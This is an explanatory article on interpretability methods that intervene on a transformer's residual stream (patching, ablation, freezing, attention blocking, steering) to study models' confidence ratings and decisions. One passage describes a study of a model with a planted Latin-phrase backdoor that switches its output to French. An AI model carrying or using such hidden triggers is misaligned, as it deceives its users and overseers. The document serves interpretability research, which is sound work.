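# Changing a language model's confidence and decisions by intervening on its residual stream

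## How a transformer carries information, and what its confidence is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each piece of text and revises these vectors in a few dozen steps before it produces the next piece. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can access these vectors during a run. Researchers overwrite a vector, hold it fixed or erase it, then let the run continue and see whether the model reports a different confidence or changes a yes to a no. They want to find where in the network a judgement such as "almost certain" forms, and which parts the final answer depends on. Understanding these experiments requires knowing how the vectors pass information along and what confidence can mean for a model that outputs a set of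 probabilities.

### The residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each token has a position, counted from the left, and the model looks up a starting vector for it, called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Much of the research on confidence uses Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights and 62 layers.

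Every layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each part computes a new vector from the current one and adds it on:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after l layers. In most current models, attention runs before the feed-forward block within each layer, so the feed-forward block receives what attention has added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to a later one. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing the opposite. The successive vectors at one position form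 its trajectory across layers.

In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compares the residual stream to an assembly line where each station makes a small adjustment. The analogy omits the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream's vector before each block reads it. The size of an addition therefore matters only relative to the vector it is added to, which is important when adding a vector by hand.

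An attention block moves information between positions using several heads. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at the positions available to it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and adds a mixture of their contents using those weights. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so within a single run, attention is the only way for the content of one position to reach another, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*.

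A language model learns to predict the next token, so its design sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. Each position can therefore read only itself and earlier positions, and the vector at the end of an answer is the same whatever text follows. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this property. Its prompt shows Gemma a trivia question and the answer Gemma gave earlier, then asks for a confidence rating. The vector at the post-answer position, the newline directly after the answer, cannot reflect that later request, so the model must have computed any information about confidence it contains without being asked.

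Only the last position can attend to the entire input, and its final vector alone determines the next token. In the confidence experiments, the last position is the colon after which Gemma outputs its rating, called the report position.

### From a vector to a probability

A fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

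p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over all tokens j. With only two candidates, yes and no, this reduces to

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(yes) − z(no))))

and only the difference between the logits is left. Logits of 5 and 3 give "yes" a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 105 and 103. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. In a real vocabulary other tokens take a share as well, but the odds between yes and no still depend on the difference alone: at 2 they stand at about 7.4 to 1.

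Experimenters tend to record the logit difference rather than the probability because softmax compresses large differences. With two possible answers, raising the difference from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. An intervention on a model that was already sure of its answer could therefore move the logits a good deal but barely change the probabilities. For a rating with ten possible values, Kumaran and colleagues take the logit of the original rating minus the mean logit of the other nine.

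A decoding rule picks a token from the model's distribution, either the most likely one or a random draw. The program appends the token to the text and runs the model again with one more position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. For example, ten tokens at 90% each give 35%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes most of this effect.

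Entropy summarises how widely a distribution spreads:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

An even split between yes and no has an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 88 to 12 has about 0.53, and certainty has 0. Entropy over tokens doesn't account for meaning. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer. A model that splits its probability between them has high entropy over tokens but no uncertainty about the amount.

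### Three meanings of confidence

Liang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, which has no true value to compare it with. Confidence is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be correct, so comparing it with the correct answer can show that it is too high or too low. Researchers measure confidence in several ways, and the results disagree often enough that it matters which method an experiment used.

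Log-probability confidence is the probability that the softmax assigns to the tokens of the model's own answer. The model does not have to state its confidence, but the experimenter needs access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

Stated confidence, which most papers call "verbal confidence", is the confidence a model expresses in its text. The prompt for Gemma offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability between 0 and 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1, and the experimenters score each reply as the midpoint of its range. The model produces the phrase by choosing among tokens, each with a logit and a probability, and these token probabilities are easy to confuse with the stated confidence. For example, a model can put 95% on the word "Likely", which in this scheme stands for a 60 to 70% chance that the answer is right.

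Then there is willingness to commit, which shows in what a model does when it is free to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured all three on the same 1,000 factual questions with four options each. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 64% right when it had to choose. With a fifth option for not answering, it took that option on 57% of the questions. They fitted a logistic curve to these choices,

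p(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)))

and found that GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its log-probability confidence stood at about 77%. That threshold belongs to a policy. The prompt had urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although in fact every question had one. A bolder prompt could plausibly have lowered the threshold without touching the confidence underneath.

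Across the four models in that study, log-probability confidence and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. An intervention that shifts one may well leave the other unchanged, and either may shift without changing how often the model answers.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. One is calibration, which means that the score matches the success rate, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Gemma answered 77% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12, which is an average gap of 12 percentage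 points.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and Gemma's stated confidence scores 0.71.

A model that assigned 77% confidence to every answer would have had an ECE of zero on those questions, but an AUROC of 0.5. A model could also have an AUROC of 1 and be badly calibrated, for example if it assigned 51% to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one.

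Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfident models, divides all logits by one constant. For GPT-4o the best constant was 4.1, which shrinks a logit difference of 2 to about 0.5 and a probability of 88% to 62%. In a yes/no task, this doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence, so the ECE improves but the AUROC stays the same. Similarly, an intervention that raises or lowers every confidence rating together can change calibration a great deal without adding any information about which answers are right.

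### Reading a vector and showing that the model uses it

The simplest way to look for confidence inside a model is a linear probe. The researcher collects the residual stream vector h from many runs at one layer and one position, labels each run (for example, by whether the answer was right), and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b predicts the label. If the score also predicts the labels of new runs, the vectors contain information about the label that a linear probe can read. For a graded quantity such as stated confidence, the probe is an ordinary regression. Probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers used it to find many kinds of information in model vectors, much of it grammatical.

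A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. At the top layer, only the last position's vector can affect the next token, so information a probe reads at other positions there cannot contribute to the prediction. In lower layers, information at those positions also has no effect unless a later attention head reads it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in a transformer that counts objects in images. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the image patches containing the objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the patches did influence the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. A plausible explanation is that late attention no longer carries the count to the position that delivers the answer.

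A more direct test is to erase the readable information and check whether performance on the task drops, a procedure that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied it to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, removing the relation between key words until probes could do no better than guess the most common label. The model's performance did not drop, although the task seems to require that relation. The model may never have relied on the part that the probes could detect, or it may have held the relation in a second form that they could not detect.

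A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which parts of a vector affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a published truth probe for Gemma 2 9B on a task where the prompt tells the model to answer True or False incorrectly. They split the vector at layer 20 into about 16,000 learned components and ranked them by their weight in the probe, and separately by how strongly they affect the logit difference between True and False. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing components that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the test used the other half, the gap shrank to 12% for the shared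 components against 8.5% for the probe-only ones, so the probe-only components also have some effect.

Probes can also miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe may fail because no single weighted sum can recover the information. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase in its training data. The phrase switches the model's output from English to French. Language probes classify the vector at the last position as English through most of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting that position at any layer prevents the switch. The test is blunt because the corruption also damages the model's other abilities, but the signal must have passed through that position at layers where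 the probes did not detect it.

Being able to read a model's confidence from the vector at some position also does not show that its reported confidence depends on that vector. Kumaran and colleagues could read Gemma's eventual confidence rating at many positions, including the newline after the answer, the token just after that newline, and a colon in the middle of the instructions. Probes could read the rating in earlier layers at the newline than at any other position tested. Adding a "high confidence" direction to the vector at the newline raised the rating, but adding one at either of the other two positions left it unchanged. To test whether the report depends on a vector, researchers have to change the vector and run the remaining layers. They can add a direction to it or use activation patching, which replaces it with a vector from another run.

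## How vectors are transplanted, frozen, erased and steered

Interventions on the residual stream differ in the vector they substitute for the original and in the number of layers where they do so. Both choices affect what we can conclude from a change in the output.

### Transplanting a vector

The method grew out of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into separate routes. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated individual parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. In one example, the text "The nurse said that" led the model to give "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14.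 With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it had taken in the run with "man".

A transplant does the same with a whole residual stream vector. The program first runs the donor prompt and stores the vector at position p after layer l. It then runs the recipient prompt and, on reaching layer l, overwrites the vector there:

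h_recipient(l, p) ← h_donor(l, p)

The later layers compute with the new vector, and attention can carry information from it to other positions. A common introductory example uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the donor prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the transplanted vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

A transplant can only reveal differences between donor and recipient, so the choice of prompts matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a transplant from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt traces the landmark, while one from an Italian translation of the prompt traces the language. To trace confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took a question for which Gemma had given a high confidence rating and replaced its post-answer vector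 with one from a low-rated question, leaving the text of the question and answer unchanged. A fall in the rating suggests that the vector carries confidence, provided that a transplant from another high-confidence question does not cause a similar fall.

Researchers rarely know in advance where to look, so they repeat the transplant at many layers and positions. The notebook *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* does this in Llama 3.3 70B. The donor prompt asks whether Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton or Michael Jackson shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the recipient prompt replaces Einstein with Taylor Swift. Both names are two tokens long, which keeps the positions aligned. Covering all 28 positions and 80 layers takes 2,240 patched runs. In early layers, transplants at Einstein's name have strong effects. By layer 34, the strongest effects are at the last position, so the information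 that decides the answer has presumably arrived there. The sweep does not identify which attention head or feed-forward block wrote that information, because each vector is the sum of everything written before it.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues called the technique an interchange intervention and used it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. If a vector stands for one of the algorithm's variables, swapping the vector should change the output as changing the variable would. "Activation patching" is now the general term.

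### Damaging the input and restoring one vector

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a version called causal tracing, in which donor and recipient start from the same text. The program runs the model once on the clean text and stores its vectors. It then damages the embeddings of the important tokens and runs the model again, which spoils the output. Finally it repeats the damaged run but puts back one clean vector:

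h_corrupted(l, p) ← h_clean(l, p)

If some of the original behaviour returns, that vector held some of the missing information in a form that later layers could use.

To damage Gemma's information about its own answer, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embedding of each answer token with the average embedding at that position in 100 other trials. They used 200 questions with high ratings, since low ratings have little room to fall. Gemma's rating dropped to "No chance", and its top token changed in every trial. They then restored one vector at a time while the damage remained at all other positions. Restoring the report position in the last layers recovered nearly all of the lost rating, but this was guaranteed, because the final vector there determines the output on its own. A more informative comparison is how early in the network each position starts to restore the rating.

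The results of activation patching depend on how the input is corrupted. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the important tokens with similar ones. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the peaks across layers were two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. Part of their evidence comes from sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Certain heads at the last position copy the right name, giving it an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean sentences. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between Mary (0.26) and John (0.21).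 Restoring the heads that normally guide them then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas doing so after a token replacement recovered all of it.

The averaged embeddings in the Gemma experiment contain no random noise, but they do not match any real token. Some of the damage may therefore come from giving the model input unlike anything in its training data.

### Measuring the effect

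Kumaran and colleagues use three measures. The first is the logit difference introduced earlier, which for a rating y\* from the clean run is

LD = z(y\*) − (1/9) Σ z(k)

where the sum runs over the nine other ratings. The rating y\* stays the same in every condition, so the measure tracks support for the original rating even when the model now prefers another one.

The output change rate is the share of trials in which the most likely token differs from the clean run. The change in confidence is the difference between the midpoints of the two runs' ratings. If an intervention moved every rating by one phrase, the change rate would be 100% but confidence would change by only 0.1. In a test set that mixes high and low ratings, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average change in confidence, but they still raise the change rate.

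Recovery expresses the effect of a restored vector as a share of what the damage took away. For any measure M,

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted) × 100%

As an illustrative example, suppose the average confidence is 0.85 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.244 after one vector is back in place. Recovery is then

(0.244 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.194 / 0.80 ≈ 24.3%

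which happens to match the figure that Kumaran and colleagues report for the post-answer position at layer 25. No single reply can score 0.244, because the ten phrases have midpoints of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Different patterns can produce the same average. Roughly a quarter of the ratings might return to 0.85 while the rest stay at 0.05, or almost all of them might rise by two phrases, to 0.25. The first pattern would mean that the vector is enough for some questions and useless for others, and the second that it helps a little everywhere.

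Recovery can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In the Llama notebook, which measures the logit of the token "Isaac", it ranges from −25% to 111%. A negative value means that the clean vector moved the output further from the clean result. Recovery is unreliable when the damage had little effect, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, since it captures partial effects and is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of all the candidate answers equally. But they warn that a patch can score well just by damaging the model. Suppose the logit difference between yes and no is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model so that both answers are equally likely brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Looking at the logits of the individual answers helps catch such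 cases.

### Erasing what is specific to one input

The opposite experiment starts from an undamaged run and removes information from it. The crudest way is to set a vector to zero, but zero has no special meaning to the later layers and may be far from any vector they normally receive. Mean ablation uses an average over N other inputs instead:

h(l, p) ← (1/N) Σ h_n(l, p)

The average keeps what all the inputs have in common, such as the token being a newline after an answer, and loses what was particular to this question. The Gemma experiment averaged over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Averaging over mostly confident trials would have inserted a vector representing fairly high confidence.

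Kumaran and colleagues argue that this average does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". This holds only if the model computes confidence from the vector non-linearly. A linear probe's score for the average vector is exactly the average of its scores for the individual vectors, so any later component that computes confidence as a weighted sum would get a middling value. If mean ablation changes the rating, it may therefore have either removed the confidence signal or set it to a middling value. In both cases, the original rating depended on what distinguished the original vector from the average.

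A third option is to transplant a vector from a corrupted run into a clean one, which removes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this to ablation because it is more precise and tends to keep the vectors closer to those the model normally produces.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Restoring a vector in a damaged run tests sufficiency, or whether the vector can bring back the behaviour while the rest of the run remains damaged. Erasing a vector in a clean run tests necessity, or whether the behaviour breaks without it. The two tests can give opposite answers.

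Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a small circuit in which components A and B feed an output that is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Circuit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A restored | Clean run with A erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs both A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first circuit, A looks useless when restored and vital when erased. In the second, A looks sufficient when restored and dispensable when erased. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of corrupting a component in a clean run equals the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run plus an interaction term:

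interaction = Y(clean) − Y(A restored) − Y(A erased) + Y(corrupted)

This is 1 for the first circuit and −1 for the second. The term reflects how much A's effect depends on activations in the rest of the model. It tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. When the prompts differed in whether one word was singular or plural, the two tests ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the corruption replaced all the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

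Transplanting a component and deleting it measure different quantities, even in a purely additive model. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that a transplant changes the output by the donor's contribution minus the recipient's, while deletion only removes the recipient's contribution. In the smallest version of Khemais's construction, two components each add −0.5 to the logit difference between yes and no in the recipient, for a total of −1, and each add +1 in the donor. Transplanting either component gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which is sufficient to flip the answer to yes. Deleting either one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still no and neither component is necessary for it.

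Magistral Small, a model that reasons in text before it answers, seems to be a real case of this. Restoring the vector at the post-answer position brought back much of the model's stated confidence, but mean-ablating that vector had no more effect than mean-ablating the one at the neighbouring control position. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text. Probes can decode the confidence rating from many of the reasoning tokens, so the report position may get the information from those tokens when the post-answer vector is ablated.

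Models can also compensate for an erased head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active only after an intervention disables the head that normally performs the function. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the erased head look less than a third as important as it was. Restoring a clean vector can also fail to recover the behaviour even when that vector matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the vector may be incompatible with the corrupted context, or the behaviour may depend on several vectors at once.

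Both words also have a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, because they apply only to a particular set of prompts, kind of damage and measure. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such an experiment supports the claim that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the place is the mechanism behind it. A vector restored at layer 25 also contains the results of all 25 layers below it, so a successful restoration doesn't show where the model computed the information.

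### One layer or a band of layers

After a transplant at a single layer, later layers keep changing the vector. If a program overwrites a position only after layer 20, each later layer adds information from the recipient's text to the donor's vector, so the donor's information may fade. The program can delay this by overwriting the position after every layer from 20 to 25.

After layer 25, the vector at the patched position is the same whether the program overwrote it across the band or only once, after layer 25. But with the band, later positions read donor vectors from layer 21 onwards, whereas with the single patch they start at layer 26. A band can therefore transfer information that other positions read before layer 26. At the report position, this makes no difference to the next token, because there is no later position to read from it.

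A positive result for a band of layers does not show that the effect depends on any particular layer in it, or even on that band. Dahiya and Blondin (*Copying Before Suppression*, 2026) transplanted the vector of a repeated name across layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M, a small research model. In a separately trained copy of the model, the effect appeared in all four non-overlapping bands they tried, though it was smaller in the last.

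Patching several components together can also have a different effect from the sum of their separate patches. Zhang and Nanda compared the two by restoring the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward blocks, first jointly and then one at a time. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum. The blocks may do something together that none of them does alone, or the joint patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Intervening on more components can also have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, the logit difference between the two names fell by less than when they removed only the 26 heads known to handle the task. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using a window only if the individual effects are small.

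### Freezing a vector

Freezing stops later layers from updating a vector. One way is to carry the vector forward unchanged. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, do this at all positions before the last one:

h(l, p) = h(k, p) for every layer l > k

When the vectors for the earlier text are frozen at layer k, the last position still runs through all its layers and reads the frozen vectors through attention. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need to process the earlier text further after layer k. Researchers can vary k to look for the layer from which this holds. A wrong answer is more ambiguous, because the model might fail even if the frozen vectors contain everything it needs. Each attention block applies its own weights to the vectors it reads, and in training a block near the top never received vectors that had skipped ten layers, so this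 mismatch could cause the failure.

The other way is to pin a vector to a value stored from another run. Vig and colleagues use this to measure what they call the direct effect. They change "nurse" to "man" in the text but hold the neuron at the value it had with "nurse". Writing y for the ratio of "he" to "she", with the text first and the source of the neuron's value second, the two effects for one sentence are

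direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Any change that remains while the neuron is pinned must have reached the output by another route. A similar test for confidence would replace a right answer in the prompt with a wrong one and pin the post-answer vector to its original value. If the confidence rating still fell as far as it does without pinning, the fall would not depend on that vector. The pin would have to cover a band of layers, because the layers above a single pinned layer would update the vector from the changed text.

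Pinning and transplanting are the same operation in code, since both overwrite a vector with a stored one. When the text says "man" and the neuron is pinned to its value from the "nurse" run, that value has also been transplanted into the "man" run. Comparing this pinned run with the "nurse" run shows how much of the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" doesn't pass through the neuron, and comparing it with the ordinary "man" run shows how much of the effect the pin prevented.

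### Blocking attention

Attention blocking leaves every vector as it is and cuts the connection between two positions. To stop position t from reading position s, the program sets the attention weight to zero in every head of the chosen layers:

a(t → s) = 0

If the intervention sets an attention weight to zero after the softmax, the remaining weights sum to less than 1. Setting the raw score to minus infinity before the softmax keeps the sum at 1 but gives the other positions more weight than before. Either method slightly changes how much information position t receives from the other positions, which is one reason to compare the intervention with blocking an unrelated position.

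Geva and colleagues used the technique in 2023 to trace how models recall facts, and Kumaran and colleagues adopted it to follow confidence from the answer to the report. They block 12 consecutive layers at a time and move this window up the network to estimate the depth at which one position reads from another. If the rating changes, the blocked connection carried relevant information at those layers. An unchanged rating is weaker evidence, because the information may have crossed in a lower layer, before the block began, or travelled through a third position. In the main Gemma prompt, more than a hundred tokens lie between the post-answer position and the report position, and any of them could pass the information on.

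### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and leaves the original in place:

h(l, p) ← h(l, p) + αv

The direction v usually comes from a comparison of two groups of runs, and α sets the strength. For Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues took the mean vector of 25 trials with the highest confidence and subtracted the mean of 25 trials with the lowest:

v = mean(h, high confidence) − mean(h, low confidence)

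They used only trials with correct answers, which keeps v from simply pointing from wrong answers to right ones. They computed a separate direction for each layer and position and scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector. With α at 2 or 5, the added vector was 6% or 15% as long as the residual stream vector. Reversing the sign of v gives a direction for lowering confidence.

Steering adds the same vector in every trial, so it can push the ratings up or down but cannot supply information about a particular question. If adding v raises the ratings and adding −v lowers them, later layers respond to that direction at that position. This does not show that the model normally uses the direction to set its confidence, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore accepts a direction as causally relevant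 only if its effect is clearly larger than that of random vectors of the same length.

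## Controls with noise, unrelated positions and matched donors

A random vector sometimes has nearly the same effect as a carefully chosen one. Dahiya and Blondin found this in Pythia 160M at an early stage of training, when the model usually gives the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one after a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced the vectors at the second "John" with vectors from a donor prompt that had a different name there. This raised the average logit difference between the correct and the repeated name from −0.753 to +0.200, while random vectors of the same length raised it to +0.167. Both interventions helped because they removed the original vectors, which at this stage pushed the model towards the wrong name, and not because they supplied something the model lacked.

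Confidence and yes/no decisions are especially easy to change by accident. Gemma's rating fell to "No chance" when it lost access to its own answer, so a lower rating after a transplant may only show that the transplant damaged the model. A disturbance that left a model guessing between yes and no would flip about half of its answers. Raising a low rating is better evidence, although a damaged model could also give a default rating that happens to be high.

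### Two uses of noise

Papers use the word "noise" for two procedures with opposite purposes. One is the necessity test, which disrupts a vector in an undamaged run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and take the replacement vector from a corrupted prompt, while Kumaran and colleagues use the same name for mean ablation. Neither version involves randomness. The other procedure is a control, in which researchers insert a random vector in place of the donor's to measure the effect of the disturbance alone. A large effect supports the researchers' claim in a necessity test but counts against it in a control.

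### Transplanting a chain of thought

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used random vectors as a control in an experiment on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K test set. The donor prompt told the model to reason step by step, and the recipient prompt contained the same problem but asked for only the final number. The researchers copied the vector of one chain-of-thought token to the last position of the recipient prompt, at the same layer. The model then wrote up to 400 more tokens, and the patch succeeded if the last number in this output was correct. They repeated this for every token in the chain at every second layer. In Llama, which has 32 layers, a chain of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches.

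| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with direct answers | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The figures in the last row depend heavily on the number of attempts. Individual patches in Llama succeeded 19.6% of the time in early layers, 31.4% in middle layers and 30.0% in late ones. Patches from donors whose chain of thought had led to a wrong answer sometimes succeeded too, but less often, at an average of about 13% per problem in Llama.

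The text that the patched runs produced suggests a more modest reading than Mehrafarin and colleagues' conclusion that single vectors can contain enough information to solve the problem. When a patch led Llama to write out a full solution, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it led to a bare number. One problem asks how long a bamboo plant that is 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day will take to reach 600 inches. The donor run did not subtract the current height and answered 20 days. After a patch from the word "find" in that faulty chain, the recipient converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted, divided and got 12. It did this calculation in writing after the patch, so the vector may have needed only to override the instruction to answer without showing steps.

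The success rate also fell from 33.6% for tokens in the first quarter of the chain of thought to 22.0% for those in the last. If the vectors mainly carried results, later tokens should do better, since the model has worked out more by then. The paper does not report a control with donors from the chain of thought for a different problem, which would help test this. If those donors succeeded as often, the transplant would be passing on a way of responding rather than a solution.

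### Mixing in noise at a fixed length

The control that Mehrafarin and colleagues did run turns the donor's vector away from its original direction without changing its length:

h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the donor's vector h, ĥ is the unit vector in the same direction, and û is a random unit vector perpendicular to h. The cosine similarity between the new vector and the original is α.

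Take h = (3, 4), which has length 5, so ĥ = (0.6, 0.8). One direction at right angles to it is û = (−0.8, 0.6). With α = 0.6, the square root is 0.8, and

h̃ = 5 × [0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6)] = (−1.4, 4.8)

This vector also has length 5. Plain weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given (0.2, 3.6), whose length is only 3.6. What later layers add has more influence over the result when the vector is shorter, so the control would have changed two things at once. With α = 0 the result is (−4, 3), which shares only its length with h.

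| α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle to the donor's vector | 0° | 41° | 60° | 76° | 90° |
| Patches that still give the correct answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude from the last figure that disturbance alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect and the content of the vectors for the rest. But they ran the control only on patches that had already succeeded, about 65,000 from 100 problems in Llama, because they reasoned that noise could turn some failed patches into successes by chance and inflate the result.

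This restriction guarantees the 100% at α = 1 and favours the real vectors. Across all patches in Llama, only about a quarter succeed. If random vectors also gave the right answer in 20% of the cases where the real vector failed, they would succeed about 20% of the time overall, not far behind the real ones. Most of the drop from 100% to 20.7% would then come from the selection. The random vectors' actual success rate in those cases is probably lower, because problems with many successful patches tend to be easy. Still, a fair comparison requires that rate, as well as the share of these problems that Llama solves without any patch.

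Replacement vectors of equal length can also disturb the run by very different amounts. Suppose the recipient's own vector in the example was (4, 3). Replacing it with the donor's (3, 4) moves it by 1.4, but replacing it with the random (−4, 3) moves it by 8, even though all three vectors have length 5. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) avoids this by matching the length of the displacement, which is the patched vector minus the original one, and accepts a comparison only if the two lengths agree to within 0.1%. For patches at several positions, it can match the total displacement or match each position separately. Matching only the total would let a control put its whole change on one token.

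If a random vector does as well as the donor's, as in Pythia, that is strong evidence that the donor's content did not matter. If it does worse, that is weaker evidence that the content mattered, because the random vector may have done more damage.

### Random and structured directions

The usual control in steering experiments is to add a random vector of the same length as the chosen one. With thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any particular direction that later layers use. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* notes that the typical cosine similarity is about 0.02 in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. This is a weak control, so a larger effect from the chosen vector shows that direction matters, but many other directions might work just as well.

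*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows how much this matters. Its prompts contain ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In the damaged prompts, the translations are in the wrong order. A steering vector built from correct prompts is meant to restore the right answer. The researchers score its effect as a share of the gain from a much larger intervention, which replaces the vectors at the last position with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and all later ones.

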